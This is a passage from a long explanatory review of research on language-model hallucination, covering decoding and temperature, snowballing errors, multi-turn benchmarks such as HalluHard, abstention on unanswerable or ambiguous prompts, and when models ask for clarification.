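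The evidence for larger models is more limited. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the circuit's activity whether a question was answerable. On the ten original models, its average accuracy was 81 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for both the sign of Δ and a similar classifier that used randomly chosen parts. On two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B, the classifier beat the sign of Δ by an average of 6.3 percentage points. This suggests that larger models have similar signals, but the researchers report no removal or amplification results for these two.

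### What the signals track

Changing a model's first words doesn't always change the rest of its reply. When Kazei pushed the hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B in an abstention direction, the model opened its replies as if to decline questions it had previously answered wrongly, usually with a phrase starting with "As". Only about a third of these replies ended as real abstentions, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing the hidden state, produced real abstentions just as often. This is a problem for the commit-abstain interventions because Nguyen and colleagues measured their effects by Δ, which is taken before the first token. The 97.6 per cent agreement between Δ and the full reply came from unaltered models and may not hold for altered ones.

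A signal that leads a model to abstain may not indicate whether its answer would be correct. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an older Gemma chat model that distinguished its correct answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, which is useful but far from reliable. Kazei tested how much adding the hidden state improved a classifier that could already predict correctness from the question's wording, topic and expected difficulty. On the 784 questions, the gain for Qwen3-1.7B was 2.4 percentage points, small enough to be noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, it was 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of factual questions. Kazei points out that Meta had trained Llama 3 to abstain on questions it answered confidently but wrongly, though the experiment can't show that this caused the difference.

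*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. A model trained to abstain on a group of hallucinations with similar hidden states abstained on only 28 per cent of another group whose hidden states varied more. Training on the varied group itself raised this to only 33 per cent. A single internal "I don't know" signal is therefore unlikely to catch every hallucination.

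### Short questions and the overload account

The Karpathy prompt has seven words, none of them irrelevant. Lindsey and colleagues could make Claude decline to answer it, or invent a paper by Batson in response to another prompt, without adding a word to either prompt. The errors depended on whether a name had activated the wrong features, so they are evidence against the strong form of the overload account.

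These experiments don't rule out the weaker claim that demand is one cause among several. A long prompt might, for instance, interfere with the "can't answer" features, and none of the experiments varied prompt length while keeping the question the same. However, the three question sets used by Nguyen and colleagues do differ in difficulty. These are averages for the ten unaltered models, judged by the sign of Δ.

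| Questions | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions with no text supplied (KUQ) | 33% | 24% |
| Questions about one passage (SQuAD 2.0) | 39% | 22% |
| Questions that combine several documents (MuSiQue) | 10% | 42% |

MuSiQue is arguably the most demanding of the three, because the model has to connect facts from different documents. Yet the models gave the fewest unsupported answers on MuSiQue and abstained most often. The testers made its questions unanswerable by removing a document, which may be easier to detect than the misleading questions in SQuAD 2.0, so the comparison isn't controlled. Still, the result is the opposite of what the overload account predicts, because on the hardest material these models mostly erred by declining questions they could have answered.

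## How errors build up while the model writes

Decoding uses the model's scores to choose a token, which then becomes part of the input for choosing the next token. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so researchers can vary the decoding method and see how much of the error rate depends on it.

### Choosing the next token

The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z. A function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, after dividing them by the temperature T:

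pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a question has three candidate answers, each one token long, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a temperature of zero the program always takes the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the share of correct answers from 67 to 100 per cent if the answer with a score of 2 is correct, but lowers it from 24 per cent to zero if the answer with a score of 1 is correct. Greedy decoding therefore prevents random slips, but if a wrong answer has the highest score, the program gives that answer every time. Lowering the temperature also can't help with a birthday that the model never learned, because if all 365 dates have the same score, dividing by T leaves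 them equal.

A low temperature can also hide a model's uncertainty. Semantic entropy, the warning signal based on how much repeated answers differ, is about 0.83 for these three candidates at T = 1 and 0.44 at T = 0.5. It falls to zero at T = 0, even though lowering the temperature adds no information to the model.

Greedy decoding can miss the most likely complete answer. Suppose the first token has a 55 per cent chance of being A and a 45 per cent chance of being B. Five equally likely endings can follow A, so each complete answer that starts with A has a probability of 11 per cent. If one ending follows B nine times out of ten, that answer has a probability of about 40 per cent, but greedy decoding has already chosen A because it was the more likely first token. Beam search keeps several partial answers and compares their total probabilities, so it could find the answer that starts with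 B. That answer may still be false, for instance if it is a popular misconception.

In practice, temperature seems to matter little. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested two models at different temperatures on a benchmark of difficult questions. The average hallucination rate of GLM-4.7 was 77.1 per cent at a temperature of 0, 77.2 per cent at 0.6 and 77.5 per cent at 1. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 60.0 per cent at 0 and 59.6 per cent at 1. These questions came without long documents. A much larger study, covered under prompt length, also varied the temperature, but with long documents.

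### How one false statement leads to another

An early false statement can make later ones more likely, because the model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, using GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, both now obsolete. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set was about whether a number was prime, the second about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third about whether a series of flights connected two cities.

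When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether 10,733 is prime, it answered "No" and claimed that 10,733 equals 3 × 3,577, which is actually 10,731. When they asked in a new session whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, GPT-4 correctly answered "No". ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 per cent of the time, and whenever that answer was wrong they went on to justify it. ChatGPT later rejected 67 per cent of the false claims in its own justifications, and GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call these rejected claims snowballed hallucinations, because the model could recognize them as false but produced them to support an answer it had already given.

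On average, ChatGPT answered 40 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 17 per cent. Those figures are a poor guide to ability, because the right answer was "Yes" for every prime-number question and "No" for every senator and flight question. A model biased towards "No" would call a prime number composite and then reject the factor it had proposed, without any snowballing. That bias can't explain the senator and flight results, where the models wrongly answered "Yes" and then rejected the supporting claim.

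The models went wrong partly because they answered before working through the question. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token. Under standard assumptions in computer science, the sequence of steps needed to check for a prime or trace a route cannot fit into that computation once the problem is large enough. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the models made no errors on the senator questions and got at most 10 per cent of the prime questions and 30 per cent of the flight questions wrong. However, about 95 per cent of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still contained a snowballed claim.

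This result gives the overload account some support, since a hard question can require more computation than the model can do in one step. But the remedy was to have the model write more, which gave it more steps. Many current models reason at length before they answer, so they should make this kind of error less often. The limit also doesn't explain the invented meanings of PGGB, which required no calculation.

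*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to learned associations. A false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the text strengthens the association with a false continuation, much as mentioning "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely.

Snowballing alone would make errors more common towards the end of a long answer. In the earlier example, an answer has 30 claims, each with a 2 per cent chance of being false. If that chance rose to 10 per cent after the first false claim, the expected number of false claims would double, from 0.6 to about 1.2, and the chance that the last claim is false would rise from 2 to about 5.5 per cent. The chance that the answer contains at least one false claim would stay at about 45 per cent, because snowballing only starts after the first error.

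### Errors over three turns of conversation

*HalluHard* tests whether something similar happens in conversations. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the model's first two answers, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. The model receives the whole conversation each time and must cite a source for its factual claims, except on programming questions, where citations are less likely.

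For the three subjects with citations, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the 250 conversations and checked up to five claims from each response. An automated judge searched the web, read the cited sources in full where it could, and counted a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it. The rate for these subjects is the share of checked claims that failed, while the rate for programming is the share of responses that contained an invented package, function or similar error. The average combines both kinds of rate, so it isn't the probability that a given claim is false.

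| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning, web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |

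Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average of the 17 configurations tested. Newer models have since replaced these, and the test is deliberately severe. Even a true statement fails if the model cites the wrong source or one that only partly supports it. In one example, a model described SimpleQA, a real paper, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although its questions were written so that the answers would not change over time.

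Web search removed most of the faulty references, but many claims were still not supported by the sources they cited. On research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent, but the cited source did not support 29.5 per cent of its claims. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, faulty references fell from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent, but 51.6 per cent of claims were still unsupported. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDF files directly from search results, so they often cited papers they had not read in full.

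The judge also makes mistakes. On just over 120 claims from ten research answers, it agreed with two human annotators on 97 per cent of the references but only 88 per cent of the content. The annotators agreed with each other about 93 per cent of the time on both. The judge's errors may therefore explain a gap of a few points between two models, but the gap between Opus 4.5 with and without search is far too large for them to explain alone.

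Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they counted how many incorrect references from the first turn of the research conversations reappeared. The share ranged from 3.7 per cent for DeepSeek's reasoning model to 20.5 per cent for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which repeated 34 of 166. For Opus 4.5 it was 3.9 per cent.

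This is weaker evidence for snowballing than it looks. Most false references did not recur, and a model that learned a paper's details incorrectly might repeat the false reference even if its first mistake were not in the context. The follow-up questions also differed from the opening ones because they were supposed to be specific, which could lead the model to more obscure facts. A cleaner test would replace the first answer with a correct one and ask the same follow-up.

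In programming, hallucination rates fell over the three turns. Fan and colleagues found that these conversations usually started with a broad request to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function or handling one unusual case, which left the model less room to make things up. A longer conversation therefore does not necessarily increase errors. The task in the later turns also matters, as it does when users split their instructions over several messages.

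Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure facts and little-known artworks and papers, and others about things that did not exist. The models abstained more often when an artwork or paper was completely invented, and hallucinated more often when it was real but obscure. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' finding that partial familiarity with a name can stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from abstaining.

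### Where errors fall in long answers

If errors build up within a single answer, they should be more common near its end. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, using summaries by four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini. They had another model score how well the source supported each claim, with 1 meaning full support, and averaged the scores within each fifth of the summary.

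In Llama's long summaries of Wikipedia articles of about 8,000 tokens, the five parts scored 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61, from first to last. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also tended to do worst at the end. Mistral 7B did not, and at several article lengths it did worst at the beginning.

Long input alone does not explain the decline. In summaries of 100 to 200 words, the drop at the end was similar whether the article had 1,000 or 8,000 tokens. Llama's long summaries could be up to 30 per cent of the article's length, so they grew with the article. Even so, overall faithfulness on a separate measure was 83 per cent at 1,000 tokens and 87 per cent at 8,000. This rise is the opposite of what the overload account predicts, although 8,000 tokens is short by current standards.

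Yang and colleagues considered whether summaries naturally become less faithful towards the end because writers put the main points first. In human-written summaries of news articles, faithfulness dipped in the middle but recovered, while in Llama's it fell below 0.6, so the decline seems to come from the model. The researchers suspect that a model increasingly attends to its own text instead of the source. Llama gave nearly four times as much attention to the last sentence of its summary as to the first or middle one, whereas Mistral attended to all three about equally. This evidence is only a correlation, and it comes from two models.

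The scoring method may exaggerate the decline. It compares each claim with one piece of the source at a time and keeps the best match, so a fair conclusion drawn from several passages can get a low score. Such conclusions are probably more common near the end of a model's summary than near the end of a news summary written by a person.

*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether length itself causes hallucination. Three models that accept both images and text described 500 photographs, and they mentioned objects that weren't in the picture more often towards the end of their responses. Zheng and colleagues then cropped the photographs to about a third of their area. In a separate test, they put two sentences of accurate description in the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made the invented objects appear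 earlier in the response, and adding more description moved them earlier still.

A fixed effect of length would not produce that shift. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models rely on context to keep a long response coherent and complete, and start to invent things when they run out of ones they can recognize. The evidence supports the claim about running out particularly well, because cropping removes objects from the picture and the added description uses up the obvious ones. It doesn't rule out an effect of length, because the researchers measured where the errors fell, not how the total changed with length.

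They also gave the models five different prompts for each photograph. On average, only about 30 per cent of the invented objects appeared in just one response, and the rest recurred under other prompts. Most of these errors were therefore not due to random sampling, which may be why changing the temperature has so little effect.

### Decoding methods that reduce errors

Some remedies limit which tokens the model can choose. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With a total of 90 per cent, nucleus sampling would drop the least likely of the three candidates above and raise the probabilities of the other two to 73 and 27 per cent. Zhang and colleagues argue that neither method can prevent snowballing because, if anything, both make an immediate "Yes" or "No" more likely. They thought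 beam search might help but had no way to test it on OpenAI's models. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 left the error rates similarly high.

Other methods change the scores before the softmax. To keep an answer close to a supplied document, one form of contrastive decoding runs the model with and without the document and combines the results:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with document − α × score without document

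The number α controls the strength of the correction. Suppose that, with the passage that wrongly says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, the model gives 1889 a score of 3 and 1899 a score of 2, and that without the passage the scores are 4 and 0. Ordinary decoding with the passage gives 1889 a probability of 73 per cent. With α = 0.5, the adjusted scores are 2.5 and 3, so 1899 becomes more likely, at 62 per cent. The correction replaces a faithfulness error with a factual one, so this kind of decoding is useful only if the document is reliable.

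AdaCAD, a 2025 method, varies the strength of this correction as the model writes. Yang and colleagues tested it on Llama's summaries of articles of about 7,000 tokens and compared it with three other approaches. Chunk-and-merge summarizes sections of the article separately and combines the results, MInference reduces the computation needed for attention by skipping parts of it, and LongWriter is a version of Llama with extra training on long outputs. The averages below are calculated from the scores for the five parts.

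| Method | First four parts | Last part | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| AdaCAD | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Chunk-and-merge | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| MInference | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| LongWriter | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Yang and colleagues rank the methods by the gap between the last part of the summary and the rest. AdaCAD ranks below using no method at all, but only because it improved the earlier parts, which widened the gap. Over the whole summary it did as well as chunk-and-merge, though chunk-and-merge would be the better choice for someone who needs the ending to be reliable. Chunk-and-merge also changes the task instead of the decoding, since the model never has to write a long summary directly from the whole article.

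Zheng and colleagues developed HalTrapper, a contrastive method for image descriptions. It first provokes hallucinations, for example by asking the model to imagine what else might be near the objects it has recognized. It treats objects that keep coming up under different prompts as suspect, then lowers their probability while the model writes the real description. They report improvements on every benchmark they used. The method suits photographs better than open questions, because the objects a model is likely to invent in a photograph are a short list of common ones, while a false answer to an open question could be almost anything.

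### How much decoding explains

The rule for picking tokens seems to explain little of the hallucination that remains after training. Changing the temperature moved the average hallucination rates in *HalluHard* by less than half a percentage point. Snowballing can explain why one error leads to others, but not the first error, which must have another cause, such as a gap in the training data or an incentive to guess.

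The reasoning a model writes before its answer can matter much more. On the legal questions in *HalluHard*, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4 per cent without reasoning and 25.7 per cent at its highest reasoning setting, although it did worse at its medium setting than at its low one. The rate for Opus 4.5 fell only from 46.2 per cent at its low setting to 44.8 per cent at its high one, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. Longer reasoning also tended to produce more references and claims, which gave the models more opportunities to be wrong.

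Whether extra text helps therefore depends partly on how the model was trained to use it. Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an admission of the mistake and a correct solution. GPT-4 already corrected itself this way in a few of their tests, so a model that makes an early error does not always go on to justify it.

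## What ambiguous and incomplete prompts do

Most of the tests so far use questions written to have exactly one right answer. Ordinary users write prompts less carefully, and when a prompt leaves something open, a model can give the wrong answer even though it has all the relevant facts.

### Four problems with a question

Some prompts have several reasonable readings. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?", which has different answers in the United States and Britain. "Who played Annie?" could refer to the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film.

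Other prompts leave out something the answer depends on. An example from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, is "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The question has only one reading, but the answer is 50 mg for a 10 kg dog and 150 mg for a 30 kg dog. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, describe the difference in terms of equations. An ambiguous prompt can translate into several different problems, each of which has a solution. An underspecified prompt translates into one problem with a value missing. If Janet had some eggs and ate one, the number left is y = x₀ − 1, and nobody can work out y without x₀. (A prompt can also leave a detail unstated but still determine the answer, as in one condition of CogLoadBench, a benchmark covered later.)

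A question can also rest on a false premise. "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" does, because he won it mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect. Other questions, such as how many intelligent species live in our galaxy, have no known answer. Asking the user for more detail can resolve an ambiguity or supply missing information, such as a weight, but it won't help when the answer is unknown.

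### Errors without ignorance

Suppose 60 per cent of the people who ask the MasterChef question mean the American series and 40 per cent mean the British broadcast. A model that has learned both dates and always gives the American one is wrong for 40 per cent of them. If it picks a reading at random in proportion to how common each one is, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time. More training on television schedules wouldn't help, because the prompt doesn't show which one the user meant.

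The problem gets worse when a question has more readings. Su and Cardie drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that human annotators had checked for ambiguity. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, with an average of 4.3 readings each. If four readings were equally common, even the best guess would satisfy only a quarter of users. Real readings are rarely equally common, so this is close to a worst case.

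### When a wrong guess is a hallucination

The American date is the wrong answer for a British viewer, but it is correct on a reasonable reading of the question. Under the definition proposed by Liu, Gangal and colleagues, whether the answer is a hallucination depends on the reference world, and the viewer was asking about Britain while the answer was about the US. It seems better to call this a misunderstanding. If the model had written "in the US, it starts on…", the same date would have been correct for everyone.

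In the dog example, the reply "give her 50 mg" assumes a weight that isn't in the prompt, and "since she weighs 10 kg" states an invented one. Both replies contain an unsupported claim, so they fit the definition of a fabrication. Accepting the premise about Einstein is a factual error, and giving a definite number of alien species is another fabrication. Recommending an expensive laptop to someone who didn't state a budget may be unhelpful, but it's a hallucination only if the model also claims that the laptop is within the budget.

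Most of the experiments don't make this distinction. They measure how often a model answers when it should have asked for clarification or abstained, or how often it fails the task, and both figures include misunderstandings as well as inventions.

### Abstaining on unanswerable questions

AbstentionBench combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some came from existing collections. For others, Kirichenko and colleagues took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. A problem about a boy making snowballs would become "How long will it take before he has 60 snowballs?" They counted a reply as an abstention, even without an outright refusal, if it admitted uncertainty, corrected a false premise or pointed out what was missing. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with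 human labels 88 per cent of the time.

Recall was the share of these questions on which a model abstained. For the 20 models, it ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made almost no difference to average recall, which was about the same for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

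Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that the reasoning models' recall was 24 per cent lower on average. The reasoning models did worse even on mathematics, the subject they had trained on most. When the researchers let one of them, s1.1, reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its recall stayed flat on one set of unanswerable problems and fell on another. Its reasoning often expressed doubt that its final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but do not state this in their answers.

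The developers of Tülu 3, a family of open models, released a copy after each stage of post-training, so comparing the copies helps to locate the cause. Recall generally improved while the model trained on example answers and human preferences, then fell after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. This agrees with the results for small models in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. For questions with missing context, however, recall had already dropped sharply during training on example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples contained too few incomplete prompts.

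It is unclear whether current reasoning models still have this weakness. The 24 per cent figure is based on two pairs of models from 2025 or earlier, and results for OpenAI's o1 at different reasoning settings were mixed. GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, declined to answer most SimpleQA questions, so reasoning does not always make a model guess.

### Finding the missing fact

A model that recognizes a gap still has to work out what to ask. QuestBench tests this with problems that would be solvable with one more fact. The model gets a list of possible questions and has to pick one that would settle the answer. For Janet's eggs, the right choice is to ask how many she had at first. Asking how many she ate wouldn't help, because the prompt already gives that number.

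The logic problems consist of rules about an imaginary person, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn". The planning problems involve stacking blocks whose starting positions are only partly known. Some of the planning problems require no clarifying question. The results below are for models given only the problem, without worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step.

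| Model | Logic | Planning | Maths in words | Maths as equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 50% | 42% | 91% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37% | 47% | 85% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 8% | 91% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 24% | 87% | 97% |

These models are all old now, but the pattern is still informative because the mathematics problems averaged only 3.5 variables, compared with 38 for logic and 46 for planning. A conventional program that searched ten steps deep found the right question in 99.8 per cent of the logic problems and 94 per cent of the planning problems.

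Li and colleagues argue that a model that can solve a complete problem may still fail to identify what is missing from an incomplete one. To test this, they counted only the problems where the model had solved at least one complete version. This restriction barely changed the scores on logic, but complete logic problems have yes-or-no answers, so a model can meet the condition by guessing. Even Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, met it on 1,101 of the 1,150 problems. The planning results are better evidence because a correct plan is hard to guess. With the same restriction, Gemini's accuracy on planning rose from 47 to 54 per cent, so it still misidentified what was missing nearly half the time.

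In another test, the models could reply "not sure" when a problem lacked information. This was the right reply to 42 per cent of the planning problems, but Gemini gave it in only 1.4 per cent of cases, Claude in 4.6 per cent and GPT-4o in 0.7 per cent.

These results give the overload account some support. On logic problems, accuracy tended to fall as the number of rules and properties rose, although the correlations were mostly weak. On planning problems, accuracy had almost no relation to the number of variables or the depth of the search. And because choosing an unhelpful question is not a hallucination, the test shows that demanding problems make gaps harder to find, but not that they make models invent things.

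### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often start with a vague request and add details as they go. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, imitated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one example, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then adds one detail per turn. If the melting comes last, a model that answers one turn too early will answer three hours.

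Researchers took 600 instructions from six tasks, including programming, database queries and summaries, and split each into pieces. Each of 15 models attempted every instruction ten times in each of three formats: the original, the pieces as a single list, and the pieces one turn at a time. On average, models scored 95 per cent as high with the list as with the original, so the splitting had lost little information. With the pieces one turn at a time, scores were 39 per cent lower than with the original. Every model did worse in this format, including the two reasoning models. The conversation stopped as soon as an answer was correct, so the models did worse despite having several chances on most tasks.

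To see what had changed, Laban and Hayashi calculated two further figures from the ten scores for each instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

A model that always succeeds on six instructions out of ten and always fails on the other four has an average of 60, an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. A model that succeeds on each instruction in six runs out of ten also averages 60, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. In the experiment, aptitude fell by 16 per cent when the instruction arrived in pieces, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent. The gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction averaged about 50 points.

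The split between aptitude and unreliability depends partly on how they are measured. Four of the six tasks were marked pass or fail, and on those a model that succeeds in only two runs out of ten still has an aptitude of 100. A large loss of ability could therefore show up mainly as unreliability. Still, models could usually do the task in some runs, which is evidence against the idea that they were incapable of it.

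Laban and Hayashi attribute the losses largely to models that answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own earlier attempts. This resembles the snowballing described in the previous section. They tested two remedies on four of the tasks. One repeated all the details in a final message, and the other repeated all the details given so far at every turn.

| Format | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
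|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, all repeated every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

When the final message repeated the whole instruction, GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than with the list alone. The main difference was the earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers. That conversation also made the input longer, which could support the overload account. However, scores did not fall in a translation task where each turn added two more sentences to translate, so having several turns is not harmful in itself.

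Lowering the temperature reduced unreliability much less when the details came one at a time than when the instructions were complete. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was still about 30 points, compared with 2.8 for the original instruction. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

These scores measure failed tasks, not hallucinations. The invented assumptions are hallucinations if the model states them as facts, but a program that misses a late requirement may contain no false claim. The conversations were also artificial, since a language model played the user and always supplied every detail in the end. Real users may never supply them all. Laban and Hayashi cite a study in which people who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat did so only 34 per cent of the time.

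### Whether newer models ask

Su and Cardie found that older models, up to GPT-4.1, almost never asked for clarification instead of guessing. Typically, more than 95 per cent of their replies to AmbigQA questions contained an answer. The Claude models asked most often, but only on about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Yet when asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones.

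The paper's title describes this as "knowing but not showing", which somewhat overstates what the models knew, because they also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would identify 100 per cent of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, correctly classifying roughly 90 per cent of the clear questions but at most 27 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made models ask for clarification even less often, probably because they treated the passages as a sign that the question had an answer.

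More recent models still seldom ask follow-up questions in ordinary chat. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 real queries from a commercial assistant and judged that more than half lacked important information. The seven models they tested, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a follow-up question for fewer than 11 per cent of those incomplete queries. Larger models showed no clear advantage.

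On longer tasks, models differ more in how often they ask for clarification. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete office tasks in a simulated company, along with a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 per cent of 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2 had on average already taken 43 per cent of its actions and Claude 50 per cent, so much of the work could have rested on a wrong assumption.

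Models asked for clarification far more often in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which split questions into pieces as Laban and Hayashi had done, but let the models search documents. Requests for clarification made up 40.7 per cent of the models' turns, nearly as many as attempts to answer (44.2 per cent). One conversation opened with a user trying to find the population of a city without naming it. Nobody could answer that without more information, whereas "Who played Annie?" looks complete. Models probably ask more readily when the gap is this obvious.

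Leading models therefore still usually answered incomplete questions in the first half of 2026, though the results varied widely between models and settings. The evidence is weaker on whether today's best models lose as much performance as the 2025 ones when instructions arrive in pieces.

### What asking achieves and what it costs

Developers can train models to ask for missing information. Zhang, Bao and colleagues removed details step by step from complete requests, so that "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" eventually became "Help me work on this article". Because they knew what they had removed, they could reward the model for the details its questions recovered from a simulated user. After training, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters asked for the missing information on more than 88 per cent of the vague requests, and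 its final answers covered more of what the user wanted. The researchers report that it did not start asking needless questions about complete requests.

An easier approach is to change the instructions. Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that described when not to answer. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often when they should, with little increase in needless abstention. According to earlier work cited in *Let Me Clarify* (2026), asking even one well-chosen clarifying question improves search results.

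Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely the best guess is to be right and on the harm if it is wrong. As before, let a correct answer score 1 and a wrong one −L, and let c be the cost to the user of an extra exchange. If the model is sure to answer correctly once the user has replied, it should ask when

c < (1 − p)(1 + L)

where p is the chance that its first guess matches what the user meant. In the MasterChef example with L = 1, asking is worthwhile at any cost below 0.8. If 95 per cent of users mean the same thing, the limit falls to 0.1, and most people would prefer an immediate answer. But with a penalty of 9, as might suit a drug dose, it rises back to 0.5.

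Models that flag too many prompts as ambiguous risk asking needless questions. Suppose a model flags 70 per cent of the ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's sample and half of the clear ones, and asks the user for clarification each time. It would ask questions on 615 of the 1,000 prompts, and roughly a third of those questions would be unnecessary. The simulated users in these experiments always reply, so the experiments don't measure how many real people would give up.

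An assistant can often avoid the extra exchange by covering the possibilities in its answer. It could give both MasterChef dates, or tell the owner to multiply the dog's weight in kilograms by 5 mg. This works well when there are two or three readings or when a simple rule covers every case, but it works poorly for a request as open-ended as "Help me work on this article".

Laban and Hayashi recommend that users whose conversation has gone wrong ask the model to list all the requirements so far, then paste that list into a new conversation. This removes the model's earlier wrong answers and puts the requirements in the list format, in which the models did nearly as well as with the original instruction.

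### Habit or capacity

Most of this evidence suggests that models tend to answer even when they should abstain, which fits the earlier argument that scoring rewards guessing. The dog question is only twelve words, and a model needs very little capacity to detect that no weight is given. Adding a system prompt made models abstain more often, even though it lengthened the input and left the parameters unchanged. If the models had been failing because the prompt was too demanding, extra instructions should not have helped.

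Training results support the same conclusion, but less clearly, because training could also teach a new skill. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to wait for the full instruction, using the model's own answers to fully stated instructions as a guide. Its accuracy on instructions that arrived in pieces rose from 44.7 to 71.7 per cent. The model stayed the same size, so it must already have had the capacity to do much better. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, also attribute the losses to a gap between what users mean and what models infer, rather than to a lack of ability.

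The logic and planning problems in QuestBench are the main exception. The models' whole task there was to choose a question to ask, and they still often chose the wrong one. When a problem has dozens of interacting variables, working out what is missing seems to be hard for a model. Asking more readily would not remove that difficulty, although a model that asked an unhelpful question would at least not have invented an answer.

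## How error rates change with prompt length

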